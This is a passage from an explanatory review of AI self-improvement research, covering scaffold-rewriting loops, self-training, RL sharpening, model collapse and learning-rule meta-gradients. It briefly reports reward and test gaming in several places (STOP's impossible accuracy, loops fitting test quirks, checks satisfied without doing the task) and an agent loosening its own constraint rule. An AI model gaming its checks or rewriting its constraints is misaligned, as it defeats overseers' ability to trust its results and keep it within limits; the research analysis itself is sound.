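| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The score rose from 0 to 0.710, but the real improvement in judging papers is probably nearer 20 points than 71. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no decisions right. The full system also scored higher than the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. The table does show that an editable meta agent can replace the adaptation that people would otherwise do by hand.

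#### What carried over to a new subject

The most informative experiment tested whether the meta agent had learned something general about improving agents. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had practised on paper review and reward design and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems. They froze the meta agent, gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader, and measured the gain in accuracy. They also moved each half of the program on its own to find out which half mattered.

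| What moved to the new subject | Median gain | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. This is some of the best evidence so far that a loop around a frozen model can improve its improver, because the comparison holds the model, the task and the number of rounds constant. However, the format problem applies here too. The starting grader scored zero because of the form of its answers, so part of the 0.62 reflects the ability to notice and repair broken output, which is a useful but fairly basic skill for an improver.

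The meta agents had also started keeping records of every version's scores and writing notes for later rounds, as a human engineer might. In one run, the notes on paper review described version 55 as 63% accurate but too harsh, and version 64 as better balanced at 61%. Version 66 had overcorrected, accepting 94% of papers, and its accuracy had dropped to 52%. The next plan was to combine the critical reasoning of version 55 with the balance of version 64.

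#### Choosing parents by hand or by learning

The hand-built rule for choosing parents gives each agent a weight that combines its score with the number of children it already has:

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − *m*))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here *α* is the agent's score, *m* is the average of the three best scores, and *n* is the number of the agent's children that run. An agent that scores exactly *m* and has one such child gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An agent that scores 0.1 less but has no such children gets 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so the rule is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

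In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with random selection and let the loop rewrite the selection rule. In every run it soon arrived at a version of the upper confidence bound, a well-known method that adds a bonus to the scores of agents with few children. The average test score on paper review and reward design was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the learned rule and 0.532 with the hand-built rule. None of the differences was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the learned rules had become too complicated and too sensitive.

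Across the experiments, improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. The researchers suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible, and they do not claim to have shown accelerating improvement.

### Faster improvement and higher ceilings

A better improver can reach the same result sooner, or it can reach a result that the old improver never would. As an example of the first, suppose a system starts at 0.40 and its ceiling is 0.80. An improver that closes half of the remaining gap in each round approaches 0.80 faster than one that closes a quarter.

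| Improver | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Closes a quarter of the gap each round | 0.705 | 0.799 |
| Closes half of the gap each round | 0.788 | 0.800 |

The better improver is well ahead after five rounds, but the two are almost level after 20. The loop approached the same ceiling more quickly but did not raise it. Someone who compared only the final scores would miss the improvement, while someone who saw only the early ones might think the ceiling had risen.

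AIDE², a system from the company Weco, builds on AIDE, an agent for machine-learning research. According to Jiang, in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, AIDE searches a tree of candidate programs, runs experiments on them and refines the promising ones. AIDE² adds an outer loop that rewrites this agent. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after eight days of rewriting itself, the agent outperformed a version that experts had tuned by hand for two years. Weco called this the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works.

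An agent that beats a hand-tuned one shows that the loop that built it is good at engineering agents, but not that the new agent is better than the old one at making further improvements. Testing that requires using each agent as the improver from the same starting point. In the comparison that Liu and colleagues describe, the two reached almost the same final performance. That gives no sign of a higher ceiling, but leaves open whether the new improver reached that level faster.

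The longer runs in *Hyperagents* show the same thing with real data. Over 50 rounds with the meta agent frozen, the experienced meta agent gained 0.62 in mathematics grading, while the original one gained nothing. When both could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, the experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 and the inexperienced ones 0.610, not a significant difference. The earlier practice gave the loop a large head start but, as far as five runs can show, improved its final score little or not at all.

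A head start is still valuable when each round costs money or takes days. If each generation of improvers could pass on such a head start, progress would speed up in calendar time. But a loop that only reaches the same final level faster will eventually stop improving, and whether it produces superintelligence depends on how high that level is.

### Writing improvements and using them

In all these loops, the same model has to write a useful change to the scaffold and then work well with the changed scaffold. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* separates these two abilities by having one model write the updates while another does the tasks. The updates consisted of skills (written procedures for a type of task) and, on one benchmark, also prompts and memories. The experiment used seven models and three benchmarks, covering software issues, the use of online tools, and tasks from many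 fields that call for specific procedures.

Which model wrote the updates made little difference. On each benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst writers' updates differed by at most 3.1 points, and no model came first on every benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, produced the largest gains on the third benchmark, 3.8 points against 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. In one data-processing task, Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to filter for one type of event. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 each wrote a skill that prescribed essentially the same steps, and Opus 4.6 solved the task with either skill.

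This result seems compatible with STOP, where GPT-3.5 made its own improver worse, because the two models had different tasks. GPT-3.5 had to rewrite a working program without breaking it, while the small Qwen model had to write down a lesson from logs. The Qwen model is also much newer. Once a model is good enough to write such lessons, extra ability seems to add little to their quality. This weakens the case for acceleration, because a loop speeds up only if better systems also make better improvements.

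The choice of model for doing the tasks mattered far more. The table gives each model's pass rate before and after updates from whichever of three writers helped it most.

| Model | Software issues | Online tools | Specific procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% → 8.0% | 3.6% → 4.6% | 0.0% → 5.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% → 40.0% | 25.0% → 29.3% | 4.7% → 5.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% → 42.0% | 28.0% → 35.0% | 0.0% → 7.0% |
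| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% → 68.4% | 42.4% → 46.0% | 5.8% → 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% → 76.0% | 54.0% → 57.2% | 24.4% → 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% → 76.8% | 61.0% → 64.6% | 25.6% → 31.4% |

Models in the middle of the range gained most, although which ones those are depends on the benchmark. The weakest model gained little on software issues and online tools, despite having the most room to improve. Tests on the third benchmark suggest that this is because it made little use of the scaffold. Qwen3-32B opened a relevant skill in 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6. When it opened one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6, and it followed them less closely as the task went on.

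The strongest models also gained little. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* attributes this to a ceiling effect, since these models already solve many tasks. That may be true for software issues, but it can't fully explain the result on the third benchmark, where Opus 4.6 ended with only about 31% of tasks solved. The model's weights may have limited its gains there, or the limit may have been the loop itself, which could edit only a few parts of the scaffold and had a fixed budget.

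Using a better model to do the work would have helped much more than using a better writer to improve the scaffold. On every benchmark, the weakest of the three models used to compare writers scored at least 18.6 points below the strongest, even when the weakest had its best writer and the strongest had its worst.

### A robot arm that learned to save requests

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) reports the most careful attempt to test whether an improvement procedure had itself improved. Its agent used a frozen model, DeepSeek-flash, to control a simulated robot arm that rearranged objects on a table. The loop could change only text, in the form of general rules and measured facts. Rules could not contain numbers, and every number in a fact had to come from the robot's own measurements. The loop kept a change only if the agent then completed at least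 three more validation episodes than before and was no less safe.

With unlimited calls to the model, the agent already solved 47 of 51 pilot tasks, which left almost no room for improvement, so Yang and Xu limited it to 14 calls per task. They then tested it in 99 episodes, covering eleven kinds of task that had not been used in the loop. The agent succeeded in 42 episodes with the starting text, and in 60 to 84 with the texts produced by five improvement runs. Most of the gain in each run came from the first or second accepted change.

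The agent had mainly learned to use fewer calls. It put a whole sequence of movements, such as lowering the gripper, grasping, lifting and placing, into one call instead of several, and it stopped checking information it already had. The number of robot actions stayed about the same or rose slightly. The loop had mostly taught the model to do within a low call limit what it could already do with a higher one. When Yang and Xu raised the limit to 20 calls, the advantage of the improved texts shrank. The agent then succeeded in 68 episodes with the starting text and in 83 to 89 with three of the improved texts.

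These habits did not suit a different model. A Qwen model succeeded in 13 episodes with one of the improved texts, down from 21 with the starting text. It miscalculated the height for grasping and did not pick up the habit of combining movements. The Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved tools, by contrast, helped every model in the table above. Better tools may transfer between models more easily than advice fitted to one model's habits.

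A simpler loop that kept every change without validation got worse, and after four rounds it succeeded in only 24 episodes. In the third round, its success rate on the training tasks was still rising, but its score on unseen tasks had halved. Its rules had begun to name specific training tasks and copy numbers from specific scenes.

#### Improving the procedure

Yang and Xu then let the system rewrite the instructions for proposing changes. In the first attempt, all three rewrites scored below the original on a separate set of tasks, and all three were full of tips for operating this particular arm. The researchers added a rule that the instructions must make sense for any robot. In the second attempt, one rewrite had 112 successes out of 144, against 83 for the original. But the original had scored 117 in the first attempt, before some small changes of wording, so the 83 may have been bad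 luck.

Yang and Xu had fixed a fresh test in advance. Each set of instructions produced three new improvement runs from the same starting text:

| Instructions | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 | 82 | 42 | 166 |
| Rewritten | 79 | 84 | 66 | 229 |

The rewritten instructions look much better, but three runs each are too few to be sure. The six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Three of these give the rewritten instructions a total of 229 or more, so chance alone would produce a result this good 15% of the time. On a second set of unseen tasks, the figure was 10%. With so few runs, it could not have been below 5%, even if every run with the rewritten instructions had beaten every run without them.

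Two of the three original runs produced no acceptable change and kept the starting text, while all three new runs produced an improvement. Yet the best results were almost the same, 82 and 84. If the overall improvement is real, it made success more reliable without clearly raising the best result. The longer hyperagent runs showed a similar pattern, with an early lead but no higher final result. The arm also touched the table in two episodes with the new texts and in none with the original ones, so the test failed the safety condition that Yang and Xu had set beforehand.

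### Why the gains level off

These experiments suggest that loops around frozen models can produce more than superficial improvements. Some gains carried over to unseen tasks, new subjects and other models, and in at least one well-controlled case the improver itself got better. The results are also consistent with the idea that a model's weights set a ceiling *V*\*(*W*), but none of the experiments measured such a ceiling, and other causes could produce the same curves.

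Gains can shrink even if the improver stays just as good, because the easiest failures disappear first. If a fifth of an agent's errors come from a clumsy editing tool, one fix removes them all, and the remaining errors may have a hundred separate causes. Gains can also shrink because a loop that works on the same 60 or 100 tasks eventually has little left to learn from them, even if the model could still improve with new ones.

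A loop can also have less room to improve than a benchmark's scale suggests. Conference reviewers disagree, so no agent could predict all their decisions, and a score of 0.710 on paper review may be closer to the practical maximum than it seems. On public coding benchmarks, a model may have seen some of the problems in training, which *Darwin Gödel Machine* notes is likely for SWE-bench. This can raise the starting score and leave the loop less to gain.

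Gaming a test can cause a plateau, and it can also hide one. The thousand-percent accuracy in STOP was easy to spot, but a loop that slowly adapts to quirks of its test would appear to keep improving after its real ability had stopped growing. Testing on unseen tasks guards against this, and when researchers report those scores, they are sometimes much lower.

Finally, most of the runs were short. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds, and a typical hyperagent run lasted 100. Runs of that length can easily miss a rare idea, such as a new kind of tool.

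A direct test would run one loop until it stalls and then restart it in two ways, once with a stronger model and the same tasks, scoring and budget, and once with the same model, a larger budget and fresh tasks. If only the stronger model got the loop improving again, the weights would be the likely cause of the stall. So far, researchers have run only parts of such a test. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the finished scaffold, the score rose from 50.0% to 59.5% without any further search, so the previous model had been limiting the system. Yang and Xu kept the same frozen model and learned text but allowed 20 calls instead of 14, and successes rose from 79 to 88, so the limit in that case was the budget.

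## Updating the weights: does training raise the ceiling?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose as soon as Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older model, but people had trained the new model. A loop that trains its own model would not have to wait for people to train a better one. Changing the weights *W* can change the ceiling *V*\*(*W*), but won't necessarily raise it. Training can damage a model, or raise its usual score without changing its best possible score.

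### A model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL, in which a language model writes the data for its own training. They call each piece of writing a self-edit. It contains training examples and sometimes settings such as the step size. In their main experiment, the system repeats four steps:

1. The model reads a short passage and writes five self-edits, each a list of things that follow from the passage.
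2. An inner loop trains a separate copy of the model on each self-edit, by ordinary gradient descent.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. An outer loop trains the original model to write more self-edits like the one whose copy did best.

For example, if a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, the model might write that construction began around 1924. The table shows how many questions Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, then answered correctly.

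| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and text written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own self-edits, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model learned to write training data that helped it at least as much as data from GPT-4.1, a far larger model. It also got better at improving itself, in a narrow sense. With the same passages and training rule, its self-edits added 6.2 points before the outer loop and 13.5 after it. Its data overtook GPT-4.1's after two rounds of the outer loop, and further rounds added less and less.

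In another experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose how to train itself on small visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). It could rotate or flip the example puzzles to get more data, and set the step size and the number of passes. The outer loop raised its success rate from 20% to 72.5%. Settings designed by people reached 100%, but only because the researchers had picked puzzles that those settings could solve.

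Neither result clearly shows a higher ceiling. The Qwen model could already understand the passages when they were in its context, so a scaffold that looked them up could have answered the same questions. Training only changed how much the model remembered, and it also forgot some of this, as its scores on earlier passages fell when it trained on new ones. The outer loop also needed questions and answers from outside the system for every passage to compute its reward. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program for changing the system, but SEAL's self-edits supply only data and settings to a fixed update rule. Learning that rule would be a separate step.

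### Choosing between the scaffold and the weights

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) tests scaffold changes and weight updates in one loop. A language model called the feedback agent reads the complete logs of another agent's attempts at a task, then either rewrites that agent's scaffold or trains its model by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, a verifier scores them, and gradient updates make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The training adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, which is a common way to save memory.

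The model, gpt-oss-120b, was given three tasks: picking the right criminal charge out of 191 from a summary of a Chinese court case, writing a fast GPU program for a calculation used in predicting protein structures, and cleaning up measurements of gene activity in single cells. On each task the feedback agent started with the scaffold and switched to training when the gains stalled.

| Task | First scaffold | Best with scaffold changes only | Best with both | Best earlier result |
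|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges, accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| GPU program, speed score | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Gene activity, quality score | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

The GPU task shows the widest gap. Scaffold changes cut the running time by about an eighth, to 12,483 microseconds, and training then cut it to 1,017. Most of the attempted programs were slow or did not compile, so the feedback agent chose a suitable training method, one that gives most of the weight to the few best attempts. On this evidence, training could still improve the system after the gains from scaffold changes had levelled off.

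The size of the gap is less certain. Training came after the scaffold search and used extra computation, and Hebbar and colleagues do not report a scaffold search with the same extra budget. On the legal task, the model wrote scripts that classify cases, and training rewarded each script for its score on the test cases. The loop therefore selected scripts for their success on the same cases that produced the final 70.1%, so that figure overstates performance. Hebbar and colleagues also warn that the scaffold and the weights can adapt to each other and to the quirks of their shared verifier, and that the resulting pair may fail when either one changes.

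The gene task shows that a large gain may need little new ability. The first trained version of the model added two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative values, since a cell can't contain a fractional or negative number of molecules. No scaffold-only round had tried this, but the untrained model could almost certainly have written those two lines if someone had suggested them. Training changed what the model tried, perhaps without changing what it was able to write.

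In SIA, training improved the agent that did the tasks, but that agent was not improving itself either. The feedback agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a separate and stronger model whose weights never changed. Hebbar and colleagues suggest training the feedback agent too, but they have not done it. In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used one model both to do the work and to improve the system, without a stronger model. Their system changes only text, however, and they note that a new field rarely has enough data and reliable reward at first to train weights.

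### Sharpening and the generation-verification gap

Many researchers suspect that the gene task is typical. In their view, self-training sharpens a model, meaning that it raises the probability of good answers the model could already produce but adds no new ones.

Sharpening is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, a difference called the generation-verification gap. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. When the gap is wide, a model can make many poor attempts and still learn from the rare good one.

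Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. About 63% of batches of 100 attempts will contain at least one solution. A verifier identifies the solution, a training step makes the reasoning that led to it more likely, and after enough such steps the model solves the problem nearly every time. If the model's chance of success is instead one in a million per attempt, almost every batch contains no solution, and the model would need about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of one success.

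Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show what happens to the gradients in that case. A common training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its batch. If attempt *i* receives the reward *r*ᵢ, its weight in the update is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

where *r̄* is the batch's average reward, *σ* is the standard deviation, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With one success in 100 attempts, *r̄* is 0.01 and *σ* is about 0.0995. The success gets a weight of about +9.9 and each failure gets −0.1, so the update pushes hard toward the successful attempt. If all 100 fail, every reward equals the average and every weight is zero. The hardest problems, which have the most to teach, contribute nothing to the update.

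Sharpening can still bring new problems within reach, because long solutions consist of shorter steps. A model that gets each step of a calculation right 40% of the time, independently of the others, solves five-step problems about 1% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. It solves 20-step problems only about once in 90 million attempts. If training on the five-step problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves 20-step problems 12% of the time and can now learn from them too, even though it has learned no new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning works this way in language models: it improves small sub-tasks that the model can already solve, and so builds long chains of reasoning that the original model did not have.

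### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers try to settle this by measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A high pass@1 means the model is reliable, while pass@256 is a rough measure of how many problems it can solve at all.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model (one that has not yet had reinforcement learning) has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set on a single attempt. If training raises that chance to 50% on six problems in ten and lowers it to zero on the rest, pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 60%.

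Yue and colleagues reported a pattern of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Their trained models did better at small *k*, but the base models caught up at large *k* and sometimes overtook them. They concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently. *ProRL* (2025) replied that longer and more carefully controlled training does extend what a model can solve. Other researchers objected to the measure, because pass@k counts a correct final answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. This matters for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common benchmark in these studies, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

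#### A few different words

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report the newest result supporting Yue's position. They trained a base model with 4 billion weights by reinforcement learning and tested it on 120 AIME problems, with up to 512 attempts at each. They also built a hybrid that generates text with the base model but uses the trained model's next word, or piece of a word, wherever the two models' top choices differ.

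| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

Training nearly doubled the score on a single attempt but did not change the score on 256 attempts. A model with 8 billion weights showed the same pattern, scoring 68.3% on 256 attempts before training and 66.8% after.

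The hybrid makes this harder to interpret, because it took only about 4% of its words from the trained model yet recovered about nine-tenths of the gain on a single attempt. The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin that way recovered about a third of the gain. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its accuracy by more than half, although the trained model uses that word often. Unlike a fixed rule, the trained model seems to pause where a check is useful.

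At 256 attempts, the hybrid solved clearly more problems than the trained model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The result suggests that the trained model's choices are more useful than its own pass@256 implies, though Zhang, Lu and colleagues do not claim that training created new lines of reasoning.

They also tested whether sharpening in the strict sense could explain the gain. They sampled the base model's answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which favours answers that were already likely. For example, two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would move to about 0.84 and 0.16. This brought no consistent benefit on the AIME problems. Sharpening does not help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Reinforcement learning favours answers that passed a check, so it adds information that the model's own probabilities do not contain.

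#### Help at the edge of ability

Cai, Fang and colleagues provide the newest evidence for the opposite view. They had a model attempt each training problem 256 times, then picked ten problems it rarely solved and ten it never solved. They briefly trained the model to imitate a teacher model's worked solutions to these problems, then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixture of problems suited to the model's level. After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

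In both results, reinforcement learning without help left pass@256 almost unchanged, so a loop that repeated such training would face the same unsolved problems in every round. A few dozen worked solutions were enough to move the boundary, but they came from another model. This supports the idea that training can raise a ceiling, but gives little evidence that a model can do so alone.

These experiments are limited evidence about a ceiling. The models had at most 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and failing 256 times does not show that a model could never succeed. If longer training keeps improving the basic steps, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues, short training runs would underestimate what reinforcement learning can add. The dispute is unresolved for the much longer runs that produce the leading models.

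### When a model learns only from itself

If a loop has no teacher and no verifier, its model can still train on its own output. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, proves that this leads to model collapse, a gradual loss of variety and accuracy. Let *P* be the true distribution of the data, for example of all human writing, and let *Q*ₜ be the distribution of the model's outputs in round *t*. The next model learns to match the mixture

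*P*′ₜ = *α*ₜ*P* + (1 − *α*ₜ)*Q*ₜ

where *α*ₜ is the share of the training signal that comes from outside the model. The theorem concerns loops in which *α*ₜ shrinks toward zero, and it describes two kinds of damage.

Rare answers tend to disappear when each model trains only on the previous model's outputs. Suppose a model produces a certain correct but unusual answer once in 1,000 outputs, and the next model trains on a sample of 1,000 outputs. The sample has a 37% chance of not containing the answer. If the answer is missing and the new model matches its sample exactly, it will never produce the answer, and neither will any later model that learns only from it. Larger samples slow this loss but do not reverse it.

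Errors also accumulate, because each round of training misses its target by a small random amount and, without outside data, nothing corrects the drift. If the average of some feature of the model's output shifts by a random step of typical size 1 each round, it will typically be about 10 away from the truth after 100 rounds. If a tenth of the training signal comes from outside, the typical distance levels off at about 2.3, however long the loop runs.

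#### Which loops escape the theorem

Zenil counts a signal as outside if its correctness does not depend on the model's current outputs. This includes fresh human data, environment feedback, simulation results and answers approved by an external verifier. If the share of outside signal stays above some fixed level, the theorem does not predict collapse, and with an ideal learner the model would converge on *P*.

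A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof by the rules of logic, regardless of the probabilities the model assigns. A timer measures how fast a GPU program runs, and a laboratory experiment can refute a prediction that every model makes. SEAL and SIA both had outside signals of this kind, so the theorem does not apply to them, but it does apply to a loop whose judge is another model that learns from the loop's own outputs. Zenil also warns that a model can learn to satisfy a fixed but crude check, such as matching a string of text, without doing the task.

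Zenil then argues that runaway self-improvement scenarios assume ever more autonomous systems, that autonomy makes *α*ₜ vanish, and that such systems must collapse. This treats independence from people as if it were independence from the world. An automated laboratory could run for years without human help and still take new measurements every day, so by Zenil's own definition its outside signal would not vanish.

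The theorem also does not establish whether a loop that avoids collapse will surpass people. A model that matched *P* perfectly would imitate human writing very well. To do better than its data, it would need a way to favour better answers over typical ones, which again requires a verifier.

### How good the verifier has to be

In their survey, Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement has been strongest where verification is strongest. They put formal proof checkers at the top of the scale and a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom. Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, derives a condition that helps to explain this pattern. A small training step can be expected to improve a model's true score if

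*ρ* > (*ηL*/2) × (*ρ*² + 1/SNR(*G*) + 1/SNR(*V*)).

*ρ* measures how well the average update points in the direction that actually improves the score. *η* is the step size, and *L* bounds how sharply the score curves as the weights change. The signal-to-noise ratios SNR(*G*) and SNR(*V*) divide the strength of the useful signal by the noise from the model's random attempts (*G*) or the verifier's mistakes (*V*). The left side represents the progress a step makes in the right direction, and the right side represents the harm a large or noisy step can do because the score curves.

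Suppose a model judges its own answers, so that both ratios are 0.1. With *ρ* = 1 and *ηL* = 0.1, the right side is 0.05 × (1 + 10 + 10) = 1.05, which exceeds 1, so the condition fails. If a better verifier raises SNR(*V*) to 1, the right side drops to 0.05 × (1 + 10 + 1) = 0.6, and the step should help. Chojecki therefore advises developers whose training has levelled off to strengthen the verifier rather than the generator. Unit tests, proof checkers and panels of judges can all strengthen a verifier.

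The inequality gives this advice only limited support. It treats both kinds of noise the same way, so less noisy attempts would help just as much. Improving the verifier is the practical choice because adding a test suite is usually easier than making a model's attempts less random. Smaller steps also help, though they slow progress. Halving *η* in the example lowers the right side to 0.525 with the same verifier. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that fails it may still improve.

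Systematic bias may be a worse problem than noise when a model judges itself. For a model that grades itself, Chojecki sets *ρ* close to 1 and treats this bias as negligible. But a model that makes a mistake because it misunderstands a rule is likely to approve the mistake too. Such errors do not cancel out over many attempts, and if they turn the average update away from real improvement, neither smaller steps nor more data will help. Zweiger and colleagues make a similar point about methods that use a model's own votes or confidence as the reward. These can work because judging is often easier than generating, but the model's current ability to judge limits them.

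### Growth that outruns the data

A loop that can retrain a model could also enlarge it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when such changes preserve the system's ability to learn. They define this as being very likely, given enough examples, to come close to the best predictor available to the system, whatever the distribution of the data.

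This depends on capacity, which they measure by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For example, predictors that label a number as positive or negative by the sign of a degree-9 polynomial can reproduce any labelling of ten points, even a random one. A perfect score on ten training points is then no evidence that the predictor will do well on an eleventh.

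Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee of learnability holds if and only if the capacity of the whole family of predictors an agent could reach by modifying itself stays below some fixed number. For example, an agent that keeps raising the degree of its polynomial predictors because each increase looks like an improvement will eventually lose the guarantee. A better optimiser can't restore it, because the guarantee depends on which predictors the agent can reach, not on how it searches among them.

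Under their remedy, the agent accepts a change only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and the new predictors stay within a capacity limit that depends on the amount of data. The agent must be unable to change the rule that enforces these conditions, because it might otherwise loosen them.

This theorem limits self-improvement less than "unlearnable" suggests. Retraining a network of fixed size does not cross the boundary, because a fixed number of weights stored with fixed precision can represent only finitely many predictors. The proof that an agent will destroy its own ability to learn also assumes that the agent values extra capacity for its own sake. Most importantly, the guarantee has to hold for the worst possible data. Large neural networks often predict well on natural data even when they could memorise their training examples, so losing the guarantee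 does not mean that learning fails.

The theorem is more useful for estimating how much data the agent needs as its capacity grows. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, it guarantees an error at most about √(*K*/*m*) above that of the best available predictor, where *K* is the capacity and *m* the number of examples. With a capacity of 100 and 10,000 examples, this limit is 0.1. If the capacity grows to 10,000 and the data stay the same, the limit rises to 1, which guarantees nothing. To keep the old guarantee, the agent would need a million examples. Wang and colleagues assume that these are independent samples from the real distribution, so the agent can't make up the difference by copying its own output.

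### Where new information comes from

Weight updates can move the ceiling, and new information could raise it. In SEAL, that information came from passages and questions that people had written. In SIA, it came from the verifier's scores, and in the curriculum experiment it also came from a teacher.

The information in a verifier's result depends on how often the model passes. If a model passes a test half the time, each result carries one bit. At a pass rate of 1%, a result carries 0.08 bits on average, and at one in a million, about 0.00002. So even a perfect verifier teaches a model very little about problems far beyond it. To keep learning, the model needs a steady supply of problems that it solves only some of the time, and these have to get harder as it improves.

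Programming and mathematics can supply many such problems, because a program can generate them and check the answers. In fields where the answer depends on an experiment, the pace of improvement also depends on how quickly experiments produce data. Weight updates can build the results into the model, but the experiments still have to be run.

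## Improving the learning rule itself by gradients

SEAL and SIA changed a model's weights but not the human-written rule that turned gradients into weight changes. Kirsch (2025) argues in *Automating AI Research* that an AI that can't improve its own learning algorithm will always be limited by the abilities of human researchers, while one that can might discover every other capability by itself. Two ways to improve the learning algorithm are meta-gradients and networks that rewrite their own weights.

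### A meta-gradient for a single weight

One training step has the form

*θ*_new = *θ* − *U*(*g*; *φ*)

where *θ* is the model's weights, *g* the gradient of the loss (the measured error), *U* the update rule and *φ* the rule's settings. In the simplest rule, *U* is *αg* and the only setting is the step size *α*. The meta-gradient is the derivative of the loss at the end of training with respect to *φ*.

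Suppose a model has one weight and its loss is ½*hθ*², where *h* is the curvature. The gradient is *hθ*, so a step multiplies the weight by 1 − *αh*. The loss after one step, and its derivative with respect to the step size, are

*L*₁ = ½*h*(1 − *αh*)²*θ*²

d*L*₁/d*α* = −*h*²(1 − *αh*)*θ*²

With *h* = 2 and *θ* = 1, the loss starts at 1. One training step with a step size of *α* = 0.1 lowers it to 0.64. The meta-gradient is −3.2, so a slightly larger step size would have lowered the loss further. If the outer program multiplies the meta-gradient by 0.05 and subtracts the result from *α*, *α* rises to 0.26, and to 0.356 in the next round. The loss after one training step falls from 0.64 to 0.23 and then to 0.08. *α* converges to 1/*h* = 0.5, where the meta-gradient is zero and a single step takes the weight to the minimum.

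The original step size, *α* = 0.1, also reaches the minimum, with a loss of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 50 steps. The better rule gets there sooner but does not lower it, because the loss function determines the minimum.

Speed still matters in practice because a large training run usually runs out of compute before it reaches a minimum, so a faster rule produces a better model with the same compute. But if the rule is only faster, a laboratory with the old rule and more compute could get the same model.

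Most research in this field concerns learned optimisers, which are small neural networks that replace a formula such as *αg*. For each weight of the model being trained, the learned optimiser receives the current gradient and averages of recent gradients, and it outputs the change to that weight. In this case, *φ* stands for the learned optimiser's own weights.

### When the rule changes the result

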